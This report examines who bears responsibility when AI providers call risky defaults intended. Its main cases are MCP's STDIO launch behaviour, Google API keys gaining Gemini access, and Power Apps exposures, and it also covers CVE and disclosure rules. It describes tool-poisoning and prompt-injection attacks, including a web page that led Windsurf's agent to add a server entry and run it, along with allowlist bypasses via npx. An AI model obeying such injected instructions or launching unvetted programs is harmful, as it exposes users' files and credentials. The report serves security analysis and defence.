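# Who is responsible when a foundation model provider calls a risky default intentional

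## Defaults, the parties involved and four kinds of responsibility

Companies that develop general AI models also publish the interfaces and toolkits that other firms use to build products on those models. Security researchers occasionally report that one of these tools behaves dangerously unless the developer changes a setting, and the company sometimes replies that the behaviour is intended and that developers must guard against it. Anthropic has replied this way about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard it started for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, and Google has done so about its API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to its services. If a software firm leaves such a setting unchanged and a clinic's patients lose their medical records as a result, there are four questions of responsibility: who has to repair the tool, who has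 to answer to a regulator, who has broken a promise, and who has to pay the patients.

### The parties

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a very large and varied body of data so that other people can use it for many tasks. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own systems.

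An invented booking assistant for medical clinics involves four parties. The foundation model provider trains the model, runs it on its own computers and lets customers send text to it over the internet. It also offers a toolkit, which is ready-made code for connections that customers would otherwise have to write themselves. The integrator, here a small software firm, uses the model and the toolkit to build the assistant, connects it to a calendar and a patient database, and sells the result. The clinic that puts the assistant on its website is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The patient who asks the assistant for an appointment is the end user, and has probably not heard of the provider or the integrator.

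In this report, "provider" on its own means the foundation model provider, except in discussions of the AI Act. The Act uses the word more broadly, for anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under their own name, so the firm that sells the booking assistant is a provider too. Article 3 also has a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a company that integrates a model into an AI system.

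Real chains are often longer than this one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships between about 9,700 organisations, using an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents. In one entry, ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, which puts a third company between the provider and the integrator. Through supply relationships alone, 924 organisations are within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 are within two steps downstream of OpenAI. These counts are rough because the search started from 36 large model providers and public documents omit private deals. The search would also miss a developer who downloads a free toolkit and tells nobody.

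### What a default is

A default is what a product does when nobody changes its settings. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has both cautious and permissive defaults. According to Cursor's online documentation as of October 2025, the agent must ask before it runs a command on the user's machine, and the user must approve each connection to an outside tool. But Workspace Trust, a feature that asks the user to choose between normal and restricted mode when opening a new project folder, is off by default.

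Cursor says the feature is off by default because restricted mode breaks the AI features people use the editor for. It recommends opening untrusted projects in a basic text editor instead. Users can turn on the prompt by adding one line to a settings file, and organisations can enforce the setting on all their machines. *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, a critical post about Cursor by the security firm Mindgard, reports that the feature was still off by default in the July 2026 documentation.

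The company hides nothing here, but it has made a choice for every user who never reads that page. The users who most need the prompt are probably the least likely to look for it.

### Bugs and risky design choices

An implementation bug is code that does not do what its author meant. Suppose a toolkit's author wanted it to start only programs on an approved list, but a typing error makes it skip the check. A researcher who reports this can expect a fix, because the researcher and the author agree on what the code should have done. Now suppose the author never planned a list, and the toolkit starts any program named in a settings field because some developers want to run their own tools. An attacker can do the same damage, but this is not an implementation bug because the code does what its author meant.

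Security engineers have long distinguished bugs from flaws. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), a report from the IEEE Center for Secure Design, describes bugs as implementation problems and flaws as the result of mistakes or oversights in design. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a well-known ranking of security risks, explains in *Insecure Design* that perfect code cannot fix an insecure design, because nobody created the controls it needs. Insecure design has its own category in the 2025 ranking, which MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* reproduces.

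These definitions fit badly when a company stands by its choice. Arce and colleagues say a flaw starts with a mistake or an oversight, and a provider that has considered the risk and kept the default admits to neither. The researcher then has to argue that the choice was poor, which is much harder to prove than a typing error.

A second difficulty is that the danger may not sit in any single component. A toolkit that starts any program does no harm while only the developer can write to the settings field, and a web page with a text box does no harm if the toolkit behind it refuses unknown programs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that in AI supply chains generally, a risk may arise from the interaction of technologies that different companies built, and may stay invisible until the last company in the chain puts the system to use.

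In tool poisoning, an attacker publishes a tool whose description contains hidden instructions, for example to send a file of passwords to the attacker. An AI model reads the description to learn what the tool does, and may obey. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined eleven frameworks, the code libraries that connect models to tools, and found none that deliberately checked descriptions for such instructions. They filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five.

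The replies differed on who should provide protection. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said the host application should do so by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, whose framework was the most downloaded in the study, wrote that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation", and closed a second report because the behaviour was "functioning as intended". Microsoft replied that its documentation describes MCP servers, the programs that supply the tools, as trusted. The company deepset expected users to vet outside servers like any other third-party service, but agreed to clarify its documentation. The MCP specification itself describes security as "implementation-defined".

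Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an accountability vacuum, but the individual rejections are not absurd. When the researchers built the description check they recommend, it caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and raised a false alarm on 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. A framework that adopted it would have annoyed some users and still let more than half of the scenarios through. Almost all the resistance to attacks came from the models, and it varied widely. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against the most resistant model and 49.7% of the time against the weakest. Each company could therefore truthfully say that others could also act, and were perhaps better placed to.

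### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" also has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane, and a court held him legally responsible for the deaths. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Hart distinguished the duties that come with a role, causation, mental capacity and liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this list to AI systems, leaving out capacity and adding moral responsibility.

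For a risky default, four narrower senses are more useful, because different institutions decide each of them:

- A party is able to fix the problem if it can change the code or the setting. This is a matter of access, and no law comes into it.
- Regulation requires a party to act if a public authority can order it to do so or fine it for failing. Two companies cannot cancel such a duty by agreement between themselves.
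- A contract binds a party to what it promised. As a rule only the other side can enforce the promise, so a patient gains little from a clause between a provider and an integrator.
- A party is liable if a court would make it compensate those who suffered damage. This can happen without any fault. Johnson's example is a company that did everything possible to make its product safe and must still pay for a defect.

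Regulatory and contractual duties are both duties of role in Hart's sense. The ability to fix something, which is not on his list of kinds of responsibility, is closer to Porter and colleagues' test that a party assigned any duty must be able to carry it out with the capabilities and support it has. For example, they consider it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

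Causation is not one of the four kinds of responsibility because it does not separate the provider from the integrator. Porter and colleagues suggest treating something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If a toolkit starts any program and a web page lets strangers name one, the attack needs both, so the provider and the integrator are both causes. That still leaves open what each of them owed and to whom.

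In a 2021 dispute over Power Apps, Microsoft's service for building web applications with little code, the different senses of responsibility did not all fall on the same party. Customers could publish lists of data through a feed. The permission check on those lists was off by default, and its switch was on a different settings tab from the switch for the feed. Customers who turned on the feed but overlooked the check exposed the list to the whole internet. Microsoft's documentation warned about this. The security firm UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June, and five days later Microsoft closed the case, having "determined that this behavior is considered to be by design" (UpGuard, *By Design*, 2021).

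UpGuard then notified 47 organisations itself. Their portals had exposed 38 million records in total, including lists of vaccination appointments in Denton County, Texas, and of what appeared to be COVID-19 tests in Maryland. Several public bodies told UpGuard that they had carried out security reviews without noticing anything. Microsoft had missed it too. One of its own portals exposed 332,000 email addresses and employee IDs used for its payroll services, which suggests that a warning in the documentation was not enough.

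Microsoft's position also had some substance. Jercich, in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*, reported Microsoft's statement that only a small subset of customers had configured their portals this way, and that its main design tool had strong privacy settings by default. SecurityWeek quoted UpGuard's view that "it is a platform issue that requires code changes to the product". Both positions can be true, though the small subset of customers still held data on a great many people.

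The customer had the duty to the public, although Microsoft had the means to prevent a repeat. Microsoft could change the default for everybody at once, and later did. A customer could secure only its own portal, and only after learning of the problem. The State of Indiana, whose health department had exposed the data of about 750,000 people, announced that it would notify them. The department's chief information officer signed a declaration that, according to UpGuard, confirms the state had misconfigured the portal. To find out whether anyone else had taken the data, the department needed access logs that only Microsoft could supply.

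Scholars disagree about how far legal responsibility should depend on that ability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that the organisation using the system remain the main responsible party, but that regulators take more account of the developers and integrators who shape the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI agents, goes further. It argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

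### The sample case

The following case is invented, including the companies and the sums.

Provider A offers a hosted model and a free open-source toolkit. The toolkit has a settings field for the name of a program, and by default the toolkit starts whatever program is named there. Firm B, an integrator, uses A's model and toolkit to build a booking assistant, which it sells to clinics in the EU. B exposes the settings field on a web page, so anyone who reaches that page can choose which program the toolkit starts.

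A security researcher reports the default to A. A replies that the behaviour is intended and adds a caution to its documentation, but leaves the default unchanged. Six months later an attacker finds B's page and enters a program of his choice, which the toolkit starts. The attacker copies the records of 10,000 patients and deletes photographs that 200 of them had stored. The loss is 400,000 euros.

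The case leaves open whether anyone at B read the caution. The toolkit has no bug and worked exactly as A intended. The model plays no part in the attack, which would have succeeded just as easily if B had used another company's model with the same toolkit. A's role is that of a publisher of ordinary, free software.

The parties differ in their ability to fix the problem. A can change the toolkit so that it starts only programs on an approved list. That would protect every integrator who installs the new version, but would break products that rely on the open field. B can remove the field from its web page, but that would protect only its own clinics. The clinics chose neither the toolkit nor the layout of the page, and can only ask B for a change or stop using the assistant. The patients can do even less. They suffered two kinds of damage: the attacker copied records that the clinics still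 have, and the photographs are gone.

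## Two defaults that providers called intended: MCP's local launch and Google's API keys

Provider A's toolkit in the sample case copies the behaviour of the official toolkits for MCP, which start whatever program a settings field names. When security researchers reported this to Anthropic in January 2026, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and kept the design. Two months earlier, Google had received a comparable report that some API keys it had told customers to publish on their websites could also give access to private data in Gemini, its AI service. Google replied that this was intended, but reclassified it as a bug a week later.

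### How MCP starts a local program

An AI application sends requests to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers through a component called the client. The client can reach a server on another computer over the web. For a server on the same computer, it generally uses the STDIO transport, which passes messages through standard input and output, the text channels that programs can use to communicate. Under the MCP specification, a client using STDIO also starts the server.

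The launch takes five steps:

1. Somebody writes a configuration entry, which names a program and the arguments to pass to it. A typical entry names the Python interpreter and a file such as "myapp.py".
2. The application hands the entry to an MCP toolkit. The security firm Cantina, which traced the code, found that the official Python toolkit keeps the program's name as ordinary text.
3. The toolkit has the operating system start that program. It does not compare the name with any list.
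4. The program runs with the permissions of the application that launched it, so it can usually read the same files and passwords.
5. The client tries to exchange MCP messages with the program. If it gets no valid answer, it reports an error.

A program that is not an MCP server fails at step five, but it has been running since step three. If it deletes a folder, it may have finished doing so before the error appears. The toolkit has only the program's name, so it has to start the program to check whether it can answer MCP messages. To reject the program earlier, the toolkit would need other information, such as a list of approved programs.

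The toolkits contain one conventional precaution. The TypeScript version starts the program directly, without a shell (the program that interprets typed commands). This stops an attacker from attaching a second command to a harmless one, but it doesn't help when the attacker chooses the program, because they can choose a shell.

This matters little when the developer writes the entry, since developers can already run any program on their own machines. Cantina lists three conditions for an attack: the product lets something set the program or its arguments, untrusted text can reach that setting, and the launched program has permissions worth abusing.

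### What OX Security found

OX Security began the research for *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* in November 2025 and published the report on 15 April 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers were examining GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users enter the command that launches a server. Any command ran, even when no server started. The researchers first suspected a LangChain adapter that GPT Researcher uses, then traced the behaviour to MCP's own toolkits.

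The simplest attack requires a web page that shows the launch field to strangers, as firm B's does in the sample case. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, lets users add MCP servers on a settings page. OX Security found 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet, and any visitor could obtain the session token that unlocked the settings. LangFlow's makers had designed it for local use, so whoever put those copies online is partly at fault.

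Letta, a commercial platform for AI agents, does not have that excuse. Its web page offered only remote connections, but its servers accepted a STDIO entry from any logged-in user who edited the request before it reached them. OX used this to run commands on Letta's production servers.

Flowise, another tool for building AI agents, had tried to prevent this problem by accepting only certain programs and stripping special characters from the input. OX bypassed these checks in a single step because the approved programs included npx, which downloads and runs software packages and has an option for running any other command. The filter in Upsonic, a framework for building agents, failed in the same way.

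Code editors with AI agents are open to a different attack, because the agent can write to the configuration file. In OX's demonstration, a developer using the editor Windsurf visited an attacker's website and copied what looked like a useful prompt. When Windsurf fetched the site, it received a different page with hidden instructions to add a server entry to the file, a technique called prompt injection. Windsurf changed the file and started the new program without asking the user. Most other editors ask before making such a change, according to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026).

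OX also submitted a harmless test entry to eleven registries, the online directories where developers look for MCP servers, and nine published it. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that GitHub rejected the entry and Cline did not respond. The test exposed a weakness in the registries more than in the launch mechanism. A developer who installs a malicious server from a directory already intends to run it, so a warning that MCP launches programs would not tell them anything they didn't know.

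OX made more than 30 reports to software makers in all. Ten products appear in its list of CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities:

| Product | CVE number | Who could run a command | OX's status, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Someone using the web interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Patched |
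| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Any visitor to the web interface | Reported |
| Fay Framework | CVE-2026-30618 | Any visitor to the web interface | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who registered an account | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Any visitor to the web interface | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Any visitor to the web interface | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Someone who got round the list of approved programs | Warning |
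| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | The author of a malicious web page | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Someone who altered a connection request | Patched |

OX prints the same number for Bisheng and Jaaz, presumably by mistake. "Reported", the status of six of the ten products, appears to mean that the maker had been told and OX knew of no fix. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* gives more than ten patched vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with OX's table. On 1 May, VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* listed fixes for LiteLLM, DocsGPT, Bisheng and Flowise, but no confirmed fix for Windsurf or Langchain-Chatchat. Some of the other makers may have released fixes since then.

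No entry in the table is for one of MCP's own toolkits. *MCP Security*, part of the documentation for the downstream library llmist, describes CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw in four official toolkits, but OX and VentureBeat both assign that number to LiteLLM. The vulnerability system has its own rules on whether a design that the vendor defends can receive an entry.

OX's firmest evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that draws on OX's full report, OX also found 7,374 vulnerable servers through Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. VentureBeat, however, describes these as public servers with the STDIO transport active. A server can use STDIO safely if no stranger can edit its launch entry, so if VentureBeat's description is right, some of the 7,374 may not be vulnerable. OX's figure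 of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is an extrapolation.

The figure of more than 150 million downloads is not a count of installations either. flyingpenguin breaks it down into 73 million for the official Python toolkit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another MCP framework. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the official toolkit, so one installation can be counted twice, and an automated build system can add to the counts every time it runs. Many people who download the toolkit will also never give strangers access to a launch field.

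### Anthropic's own words

News reports commonly say that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking their input. Only part of this is in Anthropic's own words. OX's public post quotes only one word of the reply, "expected". flyingpenguin quotes a longer statement from the full report, in which Anthropic describes the behaviour as an explicit part of STDIO servers and says "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

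VentureBeat attributes the "secure default" description to OX and treats "expected" as the only word Anthropic put on record. That seems too strict, given a first-person sentence attributed to Anthropic, but that sentence reached the public through OX. Anthropic had issued no statement of its own by May and did not answer VentureBeat's questions.

ITPro quotes another reply to OX, in which Anthropic rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reason applies to a code editor that asks before it edits its configuration, but not to LangFlow or GPT Researcher, where the attacker types the command into a web page and the server's owner is never asked for permission.

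The remark about developers' responsibility is OX's paraphrase. The nearest direct quotation comes from LangChain, which called it "the responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs". Anthropic's actions are consistent with that position. Nine days after OX first wrote, Anthropic amended the project's security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters but left the code unchanged. OX's researchers said the amendment "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive interviewed by VentureBeat, called it a meaningful step, though not a fix in the protocol.

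Other makers agreed with Anthropic. FastMCP replied that the transport starts a program by design, as the MCP specification requires. Cursor answered that the user must accept the change to the configuration file. Google told OX that the behaviour was a known issue in Gemini CLI, its command-line AI tool, and that it planned no fix in the near term.

### The case for the design and the case against it

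VentureBeat explains the argument for the design more fully than Anthropic has in public. The STDIO transport is meant to start programs on the machine of the person who configured it. Anyone who can edit the configuration already has authority to run programs there, so the toolkit grants no new authority. Notes from a meeting of the Model Context Protocol maintainers on 31 March 2026, quoted by Cantina, read "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." The project's security policy warns that the transport "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not confine the program it starts.

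On this view, a restriction would either break the transport or shift the risk to the programs it allowed. If the toolkit approved the Python interpreter, for example, an attacker could use it to run a malicious script. The designers of a universal standard also cannot predict which programs its users will want.

The phrase "secure default" makes more sense when STDIO is compared with the alternative for local servers, a small web service on the same machine. Other programs on the machine, and sometimes a malicious website, may be able to reach that service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local servers because it limits access to just the client. Anthropic's description is defensible for a developer working on a laptop, but much harder to defend for a web service that copies a visitor's text into the launch field.

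OX accepts that the transport has to start programs. Its complaint is that the toolkit treats a command fixed by the developer and a command typed by a stranger in exactly the same way, and that nothing alerts the developer to the difference. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers told ITPro. They argued that tens of thousands of implementers could not each be expected to discover the danger and deal with it, while one change to the official toolkits would protect every project that installed the update. According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed four changes and Anthropic declined them all:

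- The toolkit would start only servers described in a manifest, a file that states in advance how to run them.
- It would block high-risk programs, such as shells, by default.
- A developer who wanted to build the command from changing input would have to turn on a "dangerous mode" flag.
- Registries would have to require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

flyingpenguin calls Flowise the most important of OX's cases, because Flowise did what the maintainers ask of developers and still failed. But the case also counts against OX's proposal, because Flowise failed with a list of approved programs, which is close to what OX wanted Anthropic to build into the toolkit. A list in the toolkit would have the same problem with npx, a common way to start MCP servers. Excluding npx would break many working setups, and allowing it would let attackers through. VentureBeat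 advises companies to confine the launched program rather than rely on such lists.

A list of complete commands, arguments included, would be much more secure, because the user could only pick an entry, not supply text. OX's technical post also suggests this version, and Cantina recommends it to companies that build on MCP. It suits a web service with a dozen known tools but would not suit a developer who writes a new server every week.

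The flag is harder for the maintainers to dismiss. It would restrict nothing, so the argument that restrictions break the transport does not apply. A developer would only add one line stating that the program may run unsafe commands. This would have done little for Flowise's makers, who already knew the risk, but CSO Online reports that few developers had tried to filter commands at all, and some of the rest had presumably never thought about the risk. llmist already ships a list of approved programs that a developer can override with an explicit flag, so the idea works in at least one library. In the official toolkits, a mandatory flag would stop existing integrations that build their commands from changing input until someone added the line. Anthropic has not publicly explained how it weighed that disruption.

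### Consent and other developments

The MCP project had dealt with a related problem before OX began its research. Some applications let people install a local server with one click on a link, and the link could carry any launch command. The project adopted SEP-1024, a rule for such applications that Delimarsky (2025) proposed in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*. Before running anything, the client must show the exact command in full with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve or cancel it.

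Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command anyway, that attackers can make one look legitimate, and that clients may implement the rule badly. VentureBeat adds that some editors show the change to the configuration file without making clear that a program will run, and argues that clicking "approve" is then not informed consent. The project's current guidance requires the consent dialog but only recommends running the server in a confined environment.

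The rule also cannot stop an attack like the one on firm B. It protects users who are tricked into running a command, but on an exposed web page the attacker types the command and can consent to it himself.

Cursor distinguishes between configuration changes the user has approved and those the user has not. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Cursor's agent add a server entry without the user's approval. As Cantina recounts, Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and stopped the agent from writing to the relevant files without approval. It regards the same change as working by design once the user has accepted it.

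In May 2026 the US National Security Agency assessed the protocol as a whole. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a "flexible and underspecified design" that leaves access control, logging and message checking largely to implementers. It concludes that security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It also warns that some implementations let the computer execute hostile input, which is the general form of OX's finding.

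The assessment does not settle the dispute, though. It never names the STDIO transport, and it advises organisations to run servers locally when they handle private data. The NSA asks for clearer protocol specifications and better coding, but it wrote mainly for organisations that adopt MCP. Most of its recommendations are for them, such as checking every parameter, confining each tool with the operating system's controls, and keeping logs.

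In December 2025, a month before OX's report, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OX still wrote to Anthropic, which replied. Under the project's current policy, researchers report a flaw to the maintainers of the affected toolkit, who consult the specification's maintainers if the fault is in the specification. An open-source project that many companies support therefore controls the launch behaviour, so it is less clear who "the provider" is.

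The project could have changed the behaviour on 28 July 2026, when it released a major new version of the standard. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes several changes that break existing software, such as removing the opening exchange between client and server so that large services could spread requests over many machines. The project also tightened the rules on authorisation. But the new specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) still defines STDIO as communication with a "client-launched subprocess", and the announcement mentions no restriction on what the client may launch.

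The maintainers were thus willing to break compatibility for the sake of scale, and they gave users at least twelve months to move off the features they were retiring, so compatibility alone is a weak reason for leaving the launch unchanged. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new version moves even more of the security work from the protocol to developers and their machines. The subject remains open within the project, whose security interest group covers process isolation for STDIO and ways for clients to verify the programs they start, according to the Model Context Protocol website.

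The most recent outside evidence somewhat favours the maintainers. In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security told Newsweek that it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around MCP. Amazon confirmed one of them, a flaw in an Amazon Web Services server that let researchers bypass certain authentication checks. Co-founder Noa Hen said the flaws lay mainly in how developers had implemented MCP and did not blame any one company (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). But the flaws Newsweek describes are different from the one OX reported, so her judgement is only weak evidence about the launch field. OX could also reply that when this many developers make mistakes with a standard, its designers should make those mistakes harder to make.

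### How Google's public keys came to open Gemini

A website that shows a Google map contains the site owner's API key, which anyone can read in the page's source code. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* recounts that Google's instructions for Maps told developers to paste the key into the page. The security checklist for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, stated that such keys were not secrets. This was reasonable while the key did little more than identify the account to bill.

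Gemini accepts keys of the same format. Suppose a company created a key for its map three years ago, and last month a developer turned on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project. Unless someone had restricted the old key to particular services, it now gave access to Gemini as well. Google sent no email and showed no warning that the key had gained this access. New keys were also unrestricted by default, although the settings page had a general caution about unauthorised use.

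A stranger could then copy the key from the website and, without breaking into the company's systems, read files that the company had uploaded to Gemini. The stranger could also run up charges on its account or use up its quota so that its own services stopped working.

Leon's firm, which makes a scanner for leaked keys, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. The count is a minimum, since the archive covers only part of the web. The count does not measure how many of the projects had stored anything private in Gemini.

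The firm reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google determined that the behaviour was intended. The researchers objected and sent examples of keys from Google's own websites. One key had been on a public Google product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and it now gave them access to that API. On 2 December Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys.

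Google presented a plan on 12 December and had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini. In January it classed the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning that someone could gain more access than they should have. The researchers' 90-day publication deadline passed on 19 February 2026, while Google was still working on the underlying cause. Leon credits Google with taking the problem seriously once it had the evidence.

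Truffle Security's follow-up, *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), reports what customers said had happened to them before the fix. One developer wrote on Reddit that thieves had run up 82,000 dollars in charges within 48 hours of stealing a Gemini key. A small business owner in Canada described a bill of 10,000 dollars, and a developer in Truffle Security's online community said an attacker had cost him a million dollars. One would expect the flaw to lead to charges like these, but the individual sums are self-reported and uncertain, and Truffle Security does not show that every key came from a public web page.

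Google made the fix in stages, according to Truffle Security. On 7 May it began to block dormant keys, and it also started to require at least one restriction on any new key created in its Cloud Console. On 19 June, about four months after the flaw was published, the Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted keys, which closed the main gap for owners of old public keys. Google planned to stop accepting the old type of key for Gemini by September 2026 and replace it with "auth keys", which work only with Gemini unless the customer decides otherwise. Keys created in AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, were already of the new type.

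### Why Google reversed and Anthropic did not

Company culture is a poor explanation for the different responses, because Google sided with Anthropic in the MCP dispute. It left the launch behaviour in Gemini CLI unchanged a few weeks or months after agreeing to fix its API keys. Much of the difference must come from the problems themselves.

The two cases differ most clearly in what the customer had done. The owner of a Maps key had followed Google's instructions, and the key became dangerous because Google later changed its service. Leon argues from this sequence that a customer who never made a mistake cannot have misconfigured anything. The MCP launch field, by contrast, has always started programs, and an attack on a web service requires an integrator to let strangers reach that field. Anthropic could therefore point to somebody else's error, as Provider A can with firm B's web page.

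Google was also among the victims. Leon says the report made progress once it included Google's own keys, which made it hard to argue that a careful customer would have avoided the problem. Microsoft's own portals were also among those exposed in the Power Apps case, and Microsoft later changed its default. OX had no equivalent evidence against Anthropic. The six platforms where it ran commands belonged to other companies, and Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, requires the user to act before an attack succeeds.

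The repair was easier for Google as well. Google runs the servers that check the keys, so it could change the rule for everyone at once, and a Maps key can still display maps after losing access to Gemini. MCP's toolkits run on other people's computers, where a change takes effect only after the developer updates, and a ban on unlisted programs would remove something that many developers use. This explains why Anthropic resisted a strict list, but not why it refused the flag, which would have left every function in place.

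The large bills probably had little to do with Google's change of position, because Google reclassified the report in December 2025 and the complaints that Truffle Security describes came after the firm published its findings in February. The complaints may have sped up the changes in May and June.

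## How the vulnerability system treats behaviour a vendor calls intended

MCP's official toolkits have no CVE entry for the launch behaviour that Anthropic called expected. The CVE system, which warns the public about security problems, depends heavily on the vendor agreeing that a problem exists.

### From a report to an alert

Suppose first that provider A's toolkit has an ordinary bug, such as a typing error that makes it skip its list of approved programs. A researcher reports the bug privately to A, whose security team prepares a corrected version. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to add entries to the CVE catalogue, gives the bug a number and publishes a record naming the toolkit and the affected versions. Vulnerability databases copy the record. Firm B runs a scanner, which compares the components in B's software with those databases. The scanner alerts B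 to the problem, so B knows about it even if it delays installing the corrected version.

If A replies that the behaviour is intended, there is usually no vulnerability record, so the scanner has nothing to match and B sees no alert. A also releases no corrected version. B can still learn of the danger if someone there reads A's documentation or the news.

Products built on the toolkit can still receive their own CVE numbers, as the ten products on OX Security's list did. Rule 4.2.14 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable product gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, a single number covers them all. Developers can use the MCP launch feature safely by setting the command in advance, so separate numbers are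 appropriate under the rule. The rule also recommends separate numbers when the CNA is unsure.

The rule is sensible for the product's own customers, who need to know that it is unsafe. But a company whose product has the same weakness gets no warning if no researcher has examined that product, and a firm that has never installed LiteLLM has no reason to act on an alert about it. By contrast, when several products share the same vulnerable code, the rules require one CVE number for all of them. Whether the affected products share a number therefore depends largely on whether a CNA regards the toolkit as vulnerable code or as a safe function that others have misused.

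### Which reports vendors accept

Many companies that sell AI products give researchers no way to report a vulnerability. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 such companies, taken from the research firm Gartner's market lists. A disclosure policy explains how to report a vulnerability and what the company will consider. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay rewards for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address.

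Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies. Model providers did better than the other groups. About half of them mentioned AI problems, and 8% had no channel. The researchers then counted how often the policies put each type of AI problem in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
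| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as one customer reading another's data. They are much less willing to accept reports about what the model produces. Seven vendors excluded problems because the model was behaving as expected, and eight because the researcher could not show enough impact. Under its policy, GitHub accepts some low risks as "a security/usability trade-off". OpenAI says in its policy that some model problems "cannot be fixed directly". Google sends reports of abuse to a separate programme because such risks are "often inherent to product features".

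Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 260 academic papers and with 320 incidents that a public database recorded for these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The policies also lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

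The incident database relies on news reports and public submissions, so it probably contains too many newsworthy cases and too few quiet security failures. A vendor whose policy never mentions AI may still accept AI reports under its general terms, as Cursor has done. Most importantly for risky defaults, the study covers written policies, not replies to individual reports. It shows that "expected behaviour" is an established ground for refusal, but not how often vendors use it or how often they are right.

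### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

A vendor's refusal to call a behaviour a vulnerability does not decide whether it enters the CVE catalogue. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as behaviour that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so a behaviour can meet the definition even if it breaks no promise in the vendor's documentation. The program's rules recommend that other CVE Numbering Authorities agree when a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, but they don't recommend agreeing when the supplier finds none.

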